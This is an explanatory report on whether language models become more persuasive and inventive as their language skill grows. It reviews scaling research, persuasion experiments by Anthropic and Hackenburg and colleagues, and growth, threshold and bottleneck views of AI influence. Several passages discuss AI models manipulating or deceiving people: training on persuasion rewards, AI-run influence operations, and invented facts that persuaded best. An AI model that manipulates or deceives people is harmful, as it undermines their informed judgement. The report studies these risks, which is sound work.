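# Whether language models' persuasiveness and innovativeness grow with their linguistic skill

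## What linguistic skill, persuasiveness and innovativeness mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces the idea to the information theorist Claude Shannon, who in 1951 tested ways of predicting the next letter of an English text from the letters before it. Today's models write prose that readers often cannot tell from a person's, and this fluency has contributed to warnings that they will soon be better than people at swaying opinion and inventing things.

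Many of these warnings rest on three assumptions. The first is that a model with better language skills will change more minds. The second is that it will also produce more that is new and valuable. The third is that a model unusually good at both persuading and inventing is dangerous, so concern should rise with capability. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, if models became more inventive because they reasoned better, while their prose stayed the same, they might still be dangerous, but not for the reason usually given.

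Linguistic skill here means the ability to understand and produce fluent, correct and appropriate language, apart from what a model knows or how well it reasons. General capability is a model's overall performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Model scale is the size of the model.

### Model scale and post-training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It then compares its prediction with the actual next token and adjusts its parameters to make similar predictions more accurate. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the largest models have billions of parameters, possibly trillions.

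Researchers also measure scale by the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Chinese model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, roughly five thousand times as many. Larger models predict text better. If parameters, data and computation grow in the right proportions, prediction error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about the same fraction. These "scaling laws" describe text prediction and don't establish whether persuasiveness grows in a similar way.

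A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. Post-training is further training that teaches the model to answer. Developers may train it to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), or collect people's judgements of its answers and reward the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Two models of the same scale can behave differently after post-training.

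### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) divides command of a language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts and everyday life, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people.

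They base the division on evidence from neuroscience. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do sums. Language models have no such anatomy, so this evidence shows only that the two abilities can be separate in people. To find out whether they are separate in models, one has to examine what the models produce.

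Mahowald and colleagues compare five continuations of the phrase "The meaning of life is". The crudest comes from an n-gram model trained on *Moby Dick*, which picks each word by looking only at the two before it. It writes that life "is gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish", and the sentence never becomes coherent. A recurrent neural network, the leading design of the mid-2010s, keeps a running summary of the text, but its continuation is still broken English ("the good boy for when to remove her bigger"). GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, writes grammatically. Its verbs agree with their subjects and its relative clauses attach where they should, although a sentence like "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics" means very little. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 continuations are both grammatical and sensible. Grammatical fluency therefore arrived with GPT-2 and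 coherent sense with GPT-3. On this sample, it is hard to find any gain in language between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the two models differ greatly in knowledge and reasoning.

Five snippets are thin evidence, and Mahowald and colleagues warn against judging models by single examples, but graded tests point the same way. BLiMP, a widely used test, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. People score 89% on it. One model scored 86% after training on about as much language as a child might hear. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight models of different sizes through training on about 300 billion tokens. Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept growing. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting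 brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that well-formed prose first appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, with no similar jump in mathematics and commonsense reasoning scores.

Mahowald and colleagues also judged models' functional competence patchy, citing GPT-4's trouble with large-number arithmetic. That judgment is now dated, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that the best models matched or beat small groups of people on text versions of three neuropsychological tests. The distinction between formal and functional competence does not depend on how well models score.

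Whether linguistic skill includes functional competence matters a good deal for the claim that persuasiveness grows with linguistic skill. Mahowald and colleagues list cajoling and flattering among the things people do with functional competence. Including it therefore makes persuasion part of linguistic skill by definition, so the claim cannot turn out false. Evidence can test the claim only if linguistic skill means something close to formal competence, plus sensitivity to tone and register.

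### Why skill, capability and scale rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks (standard test sets) and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

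Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but a smaller second pattern in the data favours the contingent explanation: Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at operating computers and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence, which seems right. If the contingent explanation is correct, progress on other abilities would not by itself make models more persuasive.

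Kearns argues that model size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that a "capability" extracted from those scores can be little more than a proxy for parameter count. If a large new model changes more minds than a small old one, the cause could be its better writing, greater knowledge, better reasoning, larger training corpus, or later and more expensive post-training. Statistical adjustment does little to separate these factors while they increase together, because the data include almost no models with high skill and small size, or the reverse.

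*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The smallest scored 0.79 on grammar and the largest 0.83, despite being more than two hundred times the size. Size explained 81% of the variation in factual recall but only about half of the variation in a broader language score. The growth in that broader score was in the part closest to reasoning, which includes tests of whether one sentence follows from another. That part roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models.

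*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens with a small targeted addition, scored 78.9% on one grammatical construction, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 49.6%. This shows that the right data can substitute for size, but a result on one construction doesn't show that small models write better in general.

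Social understanding, which persuasion may require, doesn't consistently improve with model size either. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on short stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is either away or watching. Larger models were better at predicting where the owner would look for the object if the owner had been away, but worse if the owner had seen the move.

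Experimenters can also separate these factors by design, for example by giving models of different sizes the same post-training. A skill cannot explain differences between models that have both reached its ceiling. If two leading models both write faultless English, for instance, grammar cannot explain why one of them persuades more.

### How a persuasion experiment works

No test on the model alone can measure persuasiveness, because persuasion happens in the audience. Researchers therefore run randomised experiments on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a set of experiments that *Science* published in 2025, proceeded like this:

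1. Each participant, an adult in the United Kingdom, rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Chance decided whether the participant joined the treatment group or the control group.
3. Participants in the treatment group talked with a model under instructions to argue for a set position. They had to stay for two turns and could go on for ten; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.
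4. Everyone rated the statement again.
5. The researchers subtracted the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's. The result is the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

The persuasiveness of written messages can be measured more simply, by asking for people's opinions only after they read. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message of 150 to 250 words by a model or a person, or no message, and then asked for their opinion. No earlier measurement is needed because large, randomly assigned groups start out with nearly equal average opinions.

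In a hypothetical experiment, three thousand people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and researchers randomly split them into three groups of a thousand.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | 49 | (baseline) |
| Written message | 48 | 55 | 6 points |
| Conversation | 48 | 58 | 9 points |

The conversation group moved ten points, but the control group rose by one without any persuasion, so the effect of conversation is nine points. That is three points more than the message's effect of six, a relative gain of 50%. Both figures are correct, but the relative gain nearly always sounds more impressive. In the real experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 added 3.6 points to the 6.9-point effect of a written message, a relative gain of 52%.

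Chance error limits how precisely these effects can be measured. If individual ratings in the example typically spread about 25 points around the average, the margin of error on each effect is about 2.2 points either way. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings can shrink it to about 1.3 points if ratings before and after correlate at 0.8. That is precise enough to detect a three-point gap but not to rank two models that differ by one point, so comparisons of many models need tens of thousands of people. Each effect is also an average, so nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine, or that a fifth of the group moved by 45 and the rest did not move.

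Two further measures help explain an observed effect. Task completion measures whether a message is coherent, stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. It largely accounted for the advantage of larger models in the written-message experiment. Claim density, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation.

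A model may score low on persuasiveness because it argues badly or because post-training has made it refuse some requests. Ability is how persuasive a model's arguments are when it produces them, and willingness is whether it produces them when asked. An experiment that counts refusals as failed attempts doesn't separate ability from willingness.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The 0 to 100 scale measures only how far people moved, not how the persuader moved them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. The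 paper uses the term broadly and does not require an intention to deceive, so a model that invents a statistic by accident can still deceive.

Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp border between persuasion and deception. An advocate who cites only true facts but omits every fact on the other side falls somewhere between the two. In an experiment, a true argument and a fabricated one can each shift attitudes by six points, so determining which kind of influence a model exerts requires checking its claims separately.

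### Innovativeness

Innovativeness is the ability to produce things that are both new and useful or, in mathematics and science, new and correct. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a random string of words is new and a copied proof is correct.

To score novelty, researchers may count how few other people or models gave the same answer, or ask judges to rate originality. They can also compute how far an answer is in meaning from the prompt or from earlier answers, using the numerical representations of words that Millière describes, in which words of similar meaning are close together. To check whether a research result is new, they search the earlier literature. To assess usefulness, they ask judges to rate whether an idea would work, run the code, or use a proof checker to verify the argument line by line.

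Creativity tests weight novelty and usefulness differently. Divergent tests require many different and unusual answers, such as uses for a brick. Convergent tests require an answer that meets set criteria, such as one word that links three others. A high score on one type does not guarantee a high score on the other. If novelty and usefulness are simply averaged, an original but nonsensical answer can still get a respectable score.

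Novelty is especially easy to overrate in language models. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study in which most of GPT-2's sequences of five or more words did not occur in its training text. GPT-2 produced this new wording even though its sentences often made little sense. Judges who rate ideas by reading them may also overrate an idea because its description is well written.

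## Three views of what better language ability brings

People who write about capable language models hold three broad views of what further improvement will bring. On the growth view, models become more persuasive and more inventive as they become more able, with no obvious stopping point. On the threshold view, language skill helps until a model writes well enough for the job, after which its training, its instructions and the facts available to it matter more. On the bottleneck view, the audience, not the model's persuasiveness, limits influence, because people have little attention to spare, trust few sources and rarely give up settled opinions.

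These labels fit arguments better than people, because several of the writers below give reasons for more than one view. The threshold and bottleneck views are also compatible. A campaign manager could believe both that improvements in models' prose stopped mattering years ago and that elections depend on other things.

### The growth view

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the broadest claim for the power of language. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, published in *The Economist* in April 2023, he wrote that AI could now manipulate and generate language, and so had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation". Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him imagining mass-produced political content in the 2024 American presidential race, and cults whose sacred texts are written by a machine. The Christian Post reported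 that at Davos in January 2026 he extended the point to anything made of words, including religions. A machine can write a scripture in seconds, but Harari's examples also require people to believe what it writes, and it is an open question whether better language makes them more likely to.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 partly to speak about AI's dangers, gave a reason why persuasiveness might grow with linguistic skill. He told *60 Minutes* that these systems "will be very good at convincing because they'll have learned from all the novels" ever written, and from Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). In another interview, he said that models picked up manipulative skills "just from trying to predict the next word" (Schwartz, *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*). Storyboard18 reports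 that he also said in that interview that people would lose any debate with a system that knew more than they did, and that systems with more emotional intelligence would be better at manipulating people's emotions.

Only Hinton's remark about emotions comes close to being about linguistic skill. His other reasons concern what a model has read and what it knows, and someone can read all of Machiavelli and still write clumsily. Hinton's argument therefore supports a link between persuasion and knowledge at least as well as one between persuasion and language.

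*ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reports a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If persuasion can arrive first, it cannot depend on every part of general capability. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he warned that when the whole world talks to one model, it may come to influence people with no intention behind it. In his words, it "just subtly convinces you of something".

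Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) give the most careful version of the growth view in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which examines how language models might change covert or deceptive attempts to sway a target audience. They observed that training a model to predict the next word also produces abilities that nobody trained for, some of which appear only once the model is large enough. In 2017, for example, few people expected that language models would be adding and multiplying three-digit numbers by 2022. The ability to persuade through long dialogue might emerge in the same way. If it did, they warned, "many AI projects are high risk—regardless of the goals of their creators". A company building a tool to summarise contracts would also be building one that could persuade people. However, they listed the emergence of such abilities among the critical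 unknowns and did not forecast it.

A model trained only to imitate people might end up about as persuasive as the most persuasive writers in its training data. Jones and Bergen explain that developers can go further by rewarding a model directly whenever its messages persuade, much as researchers have used rewards to train programs that play Go better than the researchers do. Such a model might find weak points in human judgement that no human persuader has noticed.

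Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimated that the feedback for such training would be affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which a model tries to change someone's mind and the person then reports an opinion. Persuasion also takes minutes or hours, while running a company takes months of planning, so Barnes thought that strong persuasion might come before general strategic skill. She defined strong persuasion as an AI's ability to get about half of people to trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might be lying. In numbers she called "very made-up", she gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance for a companion chatbot with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated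 partner.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) added that many persuasive strategies are hard to use because they work only in one particular form on one particular kind of person. No human persuader has enough attempts to find the right form, but a system with records of millions of conversations has enough data to do so. Kokotajlo still expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, and predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that societies would become somewhat worse at working out what is true.

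On inventiveness, Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-3 showed the first signs of passing for a person in conversation, that GPT-5 showed the first signs of doing new science, and that GPT-6 might bring the kind of leap in science that GPT-4 had brought in conversation. An OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, as the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* notes. But progress across successive models cannot show which of their abilities was responsible.

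### The threshold view

On the threshold view, language skill helps a persuader by removing telltale faults, and once those are gone, even better language has nothing left to fix. Goldstein and colleagues describe real propaganda operations whose language gave them away. Invented locals used slang that no local would use, and networks of automated accounts posted identical text that platforms could detect. A fake news site run by Russian military intelligence was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another. A model that writes fluent and varied text removes these faults.

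The same report contains a small cost model that makes the point in numbers, although its purpose was to show when propagandists would find language models worth using. Let *w* be a worker's hourly wage, *L*ₕ the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, and *L*ᵣ the number of machine-written posts the worker can review in an hour. A share *p* of the machine's posts is usable, and each costs *c* to generate. A handwritten post costs *w*/*L*ₕ. To get one usable post from the machine, the worker must review 1/*p* posts on average, at a total cost of (*c* + *w*/*L*ᵣ)/*p*. Generation costs very little, so *c* almost drops out, and the machine is cheaper whenever

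*L*ᵣ/*L*ₕ > 1/*p*.

If one post in five is usable, the machine saves money once a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Better writing raises *p*, the share of posts that are usable, which lowers the cost of review. Going from one usable post in five to all of them cuts the review cost per usable post by 80%. Because *p* cannot exceed 1, better prose cannot lower that cost any further.

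Persuasive effect can level off for a similar reason. Suppose that a coherent message arguing the assigned side moves readers by six points and a muddled one has no effect. A model that writes coherently half the time then has an average effect of three points, which rises to 5.4 points at 90% and 5.94 at 99%. No further gain in coherence can take the average past six, but stronger evidence might, by making each coherent message more persuasive. This pattern fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that task completion largely accounted for the advantage of larger models in written messages.

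Goldstein and colleagues suggest that above the threshold, targeted training matters more than further gains in language ability. A propagandist could train a smaller, less capable model on signals of influence, such as which messages people click on, probably at lower cost than building a larger one. They note that advertisers have a commercial reason to develop the same methods. Jones and Bergen stress information, since models are trained on obscure variants of conspiracy theories, and on replies to them, that an ordinary person arguing with a believer would not know. Barnes guessed that persuading most people depends more on fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a convincing show of empathy and group loyalty than on careful and consistent argument. If she was right, a model could reach the useful level of skill early.

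A low threshold is less reassuring than it may seem, because it would mean that small, cheap models can already do most of what large ones can, and that anyone with the right training data could improve them. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that defence becomes more urgent if models learn persuasive writing easily.

There are two good objections to the threshold view. The first is that the threshold may depend on the task. A social media post needs two fluent sentences, whereas an hour's conversation needs a model that can use what the other person said earlier, detect irritation and avoid contradicting itself. Models in 2022 could write the post, but Goldstein and colleagues found that they tended to lose coherence over long outputs. Greater skill may therefore still help in long conversations after it has stopped helping in short messages. The second objection is that language has no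 single ceiling. Grammar has one, because a sentence cannot be more than correct, but it is much less clear that there is a best possible example or tone for a particular listener.

### The bottleneck view

A persuasive message has no effect if nobody reads it. Goldstein and colleagues listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience open to influence. Better language ability directly improves only the first. They also doubted that propagandists would invest much in advanced models if most operations work by flooding "attention-bound humans" with short posts, since existing models could already write those. Scarce attention is also central to the media researcher Felix Simon's argument against alarm.

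A second obstacle is that people's opinions are hard to change. Barnes argues that people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly in evolution, so short conversations with untrusted strangers should not change anyone's important behaviour very much. Evidence on political persuasion is consistent with this. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and where she found measurable effects of propaganda, they were typically one or two percentage points of vote share. MKUltra, the CIA's programme of research into mind control, also had little success. Cowen told Altman that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

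Jones and Bergen add two reasons why the effect of language models could be negligible even if the models argue well. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined their persuasion, so models may improve little on the best human messages. And if both sides of a dispute use models, the effects may cancel out.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned doubts like these into a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, objects that a limit on people need not be a limit on machines. It gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where human accuracy stuck at about 40% before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90%. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious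 and resist. The reply also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-argued people in most debates. This counts against the idea that human persuaders are already at the limit, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because changing your mind in a debate is not acting against your own interests. The reply's other examples, suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots, are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but individual cases cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened otherwise.

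A better reply to the bottleneck view is that capable models may widen the bottlenecks. Barnes points out that past persuasion involved little personal contact, since a canvasser gets only a few minutes with someone, compared with a spouse's years. Companion chatbots, tutors and assistants could supply that time at almost no cost, and people might come to trust them because they are useful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually be right to believe a highly competent assistant and so may not notice when they shouldn't, which makes a salesman the wrong model for AI persuasion. Altman thought that people trust other people far more than they trust AI, even when they shouldn't, but he also said that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, a claim in which he has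 an obvious interest.

Kokotajlo noted that even a 10% improvement in how well a message spreads would be a big deal, and simple arithmetic supports this in some cases. If each reader passes a message on to 0.95 others on average, it dies out after reaching about 20 people for every original reader. If the rate rises by 10%, to 1.045, each round of readers is larger than the last. This calculation assumes that nobody else's messages improve, which is unlikely because messages compete for attention.

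### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Does persuasive effect keep rising with scale and capability? Slowing growth and a ceiling are easy to confuse. If every tenfold increase in computation added one point, the effect would never stop rising, though each new point would cost ten times as much computation as the one before. Over the range of models that anyone has tested, a curve approaching a ceiling could look much the same. In Anthropic's 2024 comparison, newer generations of its models wrote more persuasive arguments, but much besides language had changed between them.

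2. Is language the cause? To find out, researchers would have to vary the wording while keeping the claims and evidence fixed, and then do the reverse. If readers respond to new evidence and hardly at all to better sentences, linguistic skill is at most a condition for persuasion among models that already write well.

3. Does invention follow the same path? There is a reason to expect that it does not. A computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply, but only people can show whether they have changed their minds, and what they report straight afterwards may not last. In *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor guessed for this reason that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, roughly the opposite of Altman's order, and then admitted to doubts, since models already argue well and training might improve them.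 AlphaFold is a reminder that a system can advance science without writing any prose.

4. Does a laboratory effect become power in the world? Participants in an experiment agree to read the message, and usually nobody argues back. Barnes also distinguishes the beliefs that guide what people do from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. She suspected that the second kind is easier to change and matters less. A shift of nine points on a rating scale could be of either kind.

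Some findings would tell strongly for or against each view.

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Larger and more capable models keep persuading more, even when all the models compared write fluently and have had the same post-training. Original, correct results increase along with them. | The newest models persuade no better than much older ones that follow the same instructions. |
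| Threshold | Among fluent models, a change of training, instructions or facts makes more difference than a change of size. | Better wording alone, with the same claims and evidence, goes on changing more minds. |
| Bottleneck | Models that persuade well in experiments barely affect votes, purchases or lasting opinions in ordinary life. | People who use a persuasive model in ordinary life act differently months later, despite opposing messages. |

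## Whether bigger models write more persuasive messages

The simplest way to test whether persuasiveness grows with linguistic skill is to have models of different sizes write short messages and compare how many minds they change. Researchers ran two such experiments in or shortly before spring 2024. One compared five models from a single company and found that persuasiveness rose steadily with each generation. The other compared two dozen models, from 70 million parameters up to the largest then on sale, and found that persuasiveness rose with size at first but soon levelled off.

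### Anthropic's comparison of model generations

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, April 2024) compared two compact models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) with three larger ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). All five are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side, 56 in all. For every claim, each model wrote arguments of about 250 words under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case that would win over a sceptic, another told the model to write as an expert in rhetoric, a third asked for logical reasoning, and the last allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Three people also wrote arguments for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author.

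In a study by Anthropic, 3,832 people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. Three people judged each argument, giving about 670 ratings per model. Within each class of model, every new generation moved readers further than the one before. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive model, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the human writers. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive "as models get larger and more capable".

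The experiment does not show that larger models are more persuasive, because Anthropic did not give the models' sizes, and successive generations also differ in their training data and post-training. The trend among the compact models is based on only two models. The seven-point scale was also coarse. One step equals about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and most readers moved by one step or not at all.

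The control condition was also weak. Some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This shows that people were not answering at random. But a reader who changes a rating slightly on space ethics to be polite will not do the same for the freezing point of water, so some of the measured persuasion may have been politeness. Politeness would raise every model's score by a similar amount, so it cannot explain the differences between generations.

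Comparing the four prompts is more informative about the role of language than comparing model generations. Rhetorical and emotional writing worked less well than logic and evidence, and the prompt that allowed invented facts worked best overall. The same models, with the same command of English, were more or less persuasive depending on what they put into the argument. Asking a model for rhetoric doesn't give it greater rhetorical skill, but the result still favours the threshold view.

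### The curve of effect against size

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the written-message experiment described earlier, dealt with most of these problems. The researchers took 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. The models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave the pretrained version of each model the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, so differences in post-training cannot explain differences among these 22. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as their developers had released them.

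Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten American political issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and veterans' healthcare, making 720 messages. About three quarters of the participants read a model's message, 5% read one written by a person and 20% read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

Bigger models did better, and the analysis that the team had registered in advance described the gain with a logarithm. If *E*(*N*) is the persuasive effect of a model with *N* parameters, then

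*E*(*N*₂) − *E*(*N*₁) = 1.26 × ln(*N*₂/*N*₁).

The estimated difference in persuasiveness between two models depends only on the ratio of their sizes. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so each tenfold increase in size adds 1.26 × 2.3, or 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). Each doubling adds about 0.9 points.

| Increase in parameters | Parameters added | Gain in effect | Gain per added billion |
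|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion to 7 billion | 6.3 billion | 2.9 points | 0.46 points |
| 7 billion to 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 points | 0.046 points |
| 70 billion to 700 billion | 630 billion | 2.9 points | 0.0046 points |

These returns diminish sharply but have no ceiling. To check whether persuasiveness does level off, the team tried several other curves in an analysis that it had not preregistered. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off towards a maximum. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than one point, and that even 30 trillion would add only 1.25 points. The logarithmic formula predicts a gain of 2.9 points from 300 billion to 3 trillion, and a power law could imply gains of up to five points.

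The data only weakly distinguish these curves. When the team predicted each model's result from the results of all the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The sizes of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are also unknown. The team assumed 300 billion parameters for each, while unconfirmed reports put them nearer 1.7 trillion. If those reports are right, the case for a ceiling is stronger, because the models needed far more parameters to gain the same modest advantage.

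Direct comparisons between models suggest the same thing. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. The random assignment rules imply that about 2,400 people read messages from each of the two commercial models, but only about 350 read messages from each small one. If opinions varied as much as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error on such a comparison is about three points, so a gap of one or two points could go undetected. But the logarithmic formula predicts a gap of 4.7 points between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, which would probably have been detected. Qwen1.5-7B may have scored well by chance, as one or two models out of 24 are likely to, but Llama 2 13B also came close to the commercial models.

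How much model size helped also depended on the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that messages about affirmative action had a small effect that levelled off early as models grew, while messages about veterans' healthcare had a larger effect that kept rising for longer. On issues within one standard deviation of the average, a tenfold increase in size added between about one and five points. A single curve for persuasion therefore averages over issues on which people are more and less willing to change their minds.

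### What task completion explains

To find out why larger models did better, the team measured the messages' length, variety of vocabulary, standard readability score, and proportions of moral and emotional words. None of these features significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

Task completion predicted how persuasive a model's messages were. Each message could score up to 3, with one point for legibility (mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar), one for keeping to the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 97% of their judgements, and a third settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the agreed scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the full set. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. The effect rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. GPT-4 Turbo and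 Claude 3 Opus both scored the full 3.

The team then adjusted for task completion, in effect comparing models with the same score. Suppose that a model with 400 million parameters scores 1.8 and persuades nobody, while two models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters both score 3 and move readers by eight points. Persuasive effect tends to rise with size across the three models, but the extra 293 billion parameters make no difference between the two that score 3. The real data were less tidy but showed a similar pattern. After the adjustment, the link between size and persuasive effect shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted the effect.

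Accounts of this result vary in strength. According to the preprint, size appeared to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent" that it improved task completion. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, told the public that the largest models' edge "wasn't due to some rhetorical magic". The published paper calls task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size might have its effect. That wording fits the evidence, because the researchers did not assign task completion at random and had not planned the analysis in advance. Any other skill that models acquire at about the same size would produce much the same pattern.

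### Whether the adjustment removes the ability in question

Legibility is part of linguistic skill, so adjusting for task completion removes some of the skill whose effect is in question. A study of whether exercise prolongs life would have the same flaw if it compared only equally fit people, because exercise improves fitness.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Bigger models do write more persuasive messages, and the unadjusted figure of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size is the right measure of that. The adjustment helps answer the narrower question of whether size brings any advantage beyond writing readable English on the right subject and for the right side. For messages of about 200 words, the experiment found no clear sign that it does.

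Task completion also combines different skills. One of its three points is for the quality of the English, and the other two depend on understanding and following the instruction. Some of the instructions were easy to get backwards. One asked for an argument that the United States "SHOULD NOT ban the use of solitary confinement for juveniles in prison", and a weak model could respond with a fluent attack on solitary confinement. That message would lose only one point, yet it would push readers in the wrong direction. The combined score therefore doesn't separate the small models' failures in English from their failures in understanding. Since even very small models do fairly well on grammar tests, misunderstanding may account for much of the failure, although the preprint describes the very smallest model's messages as both off-topic and incoherent.

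Experiments that change the writing directly avoid this problem. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, found that spelling errors and shouting capitalization each made readers trust online health information less. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* reports that each additional error reduces trust further. These experiments measured trust, not whether readers changed their minds, but they make it plausible that legibility itself matters, not only the abilities that accompany it.

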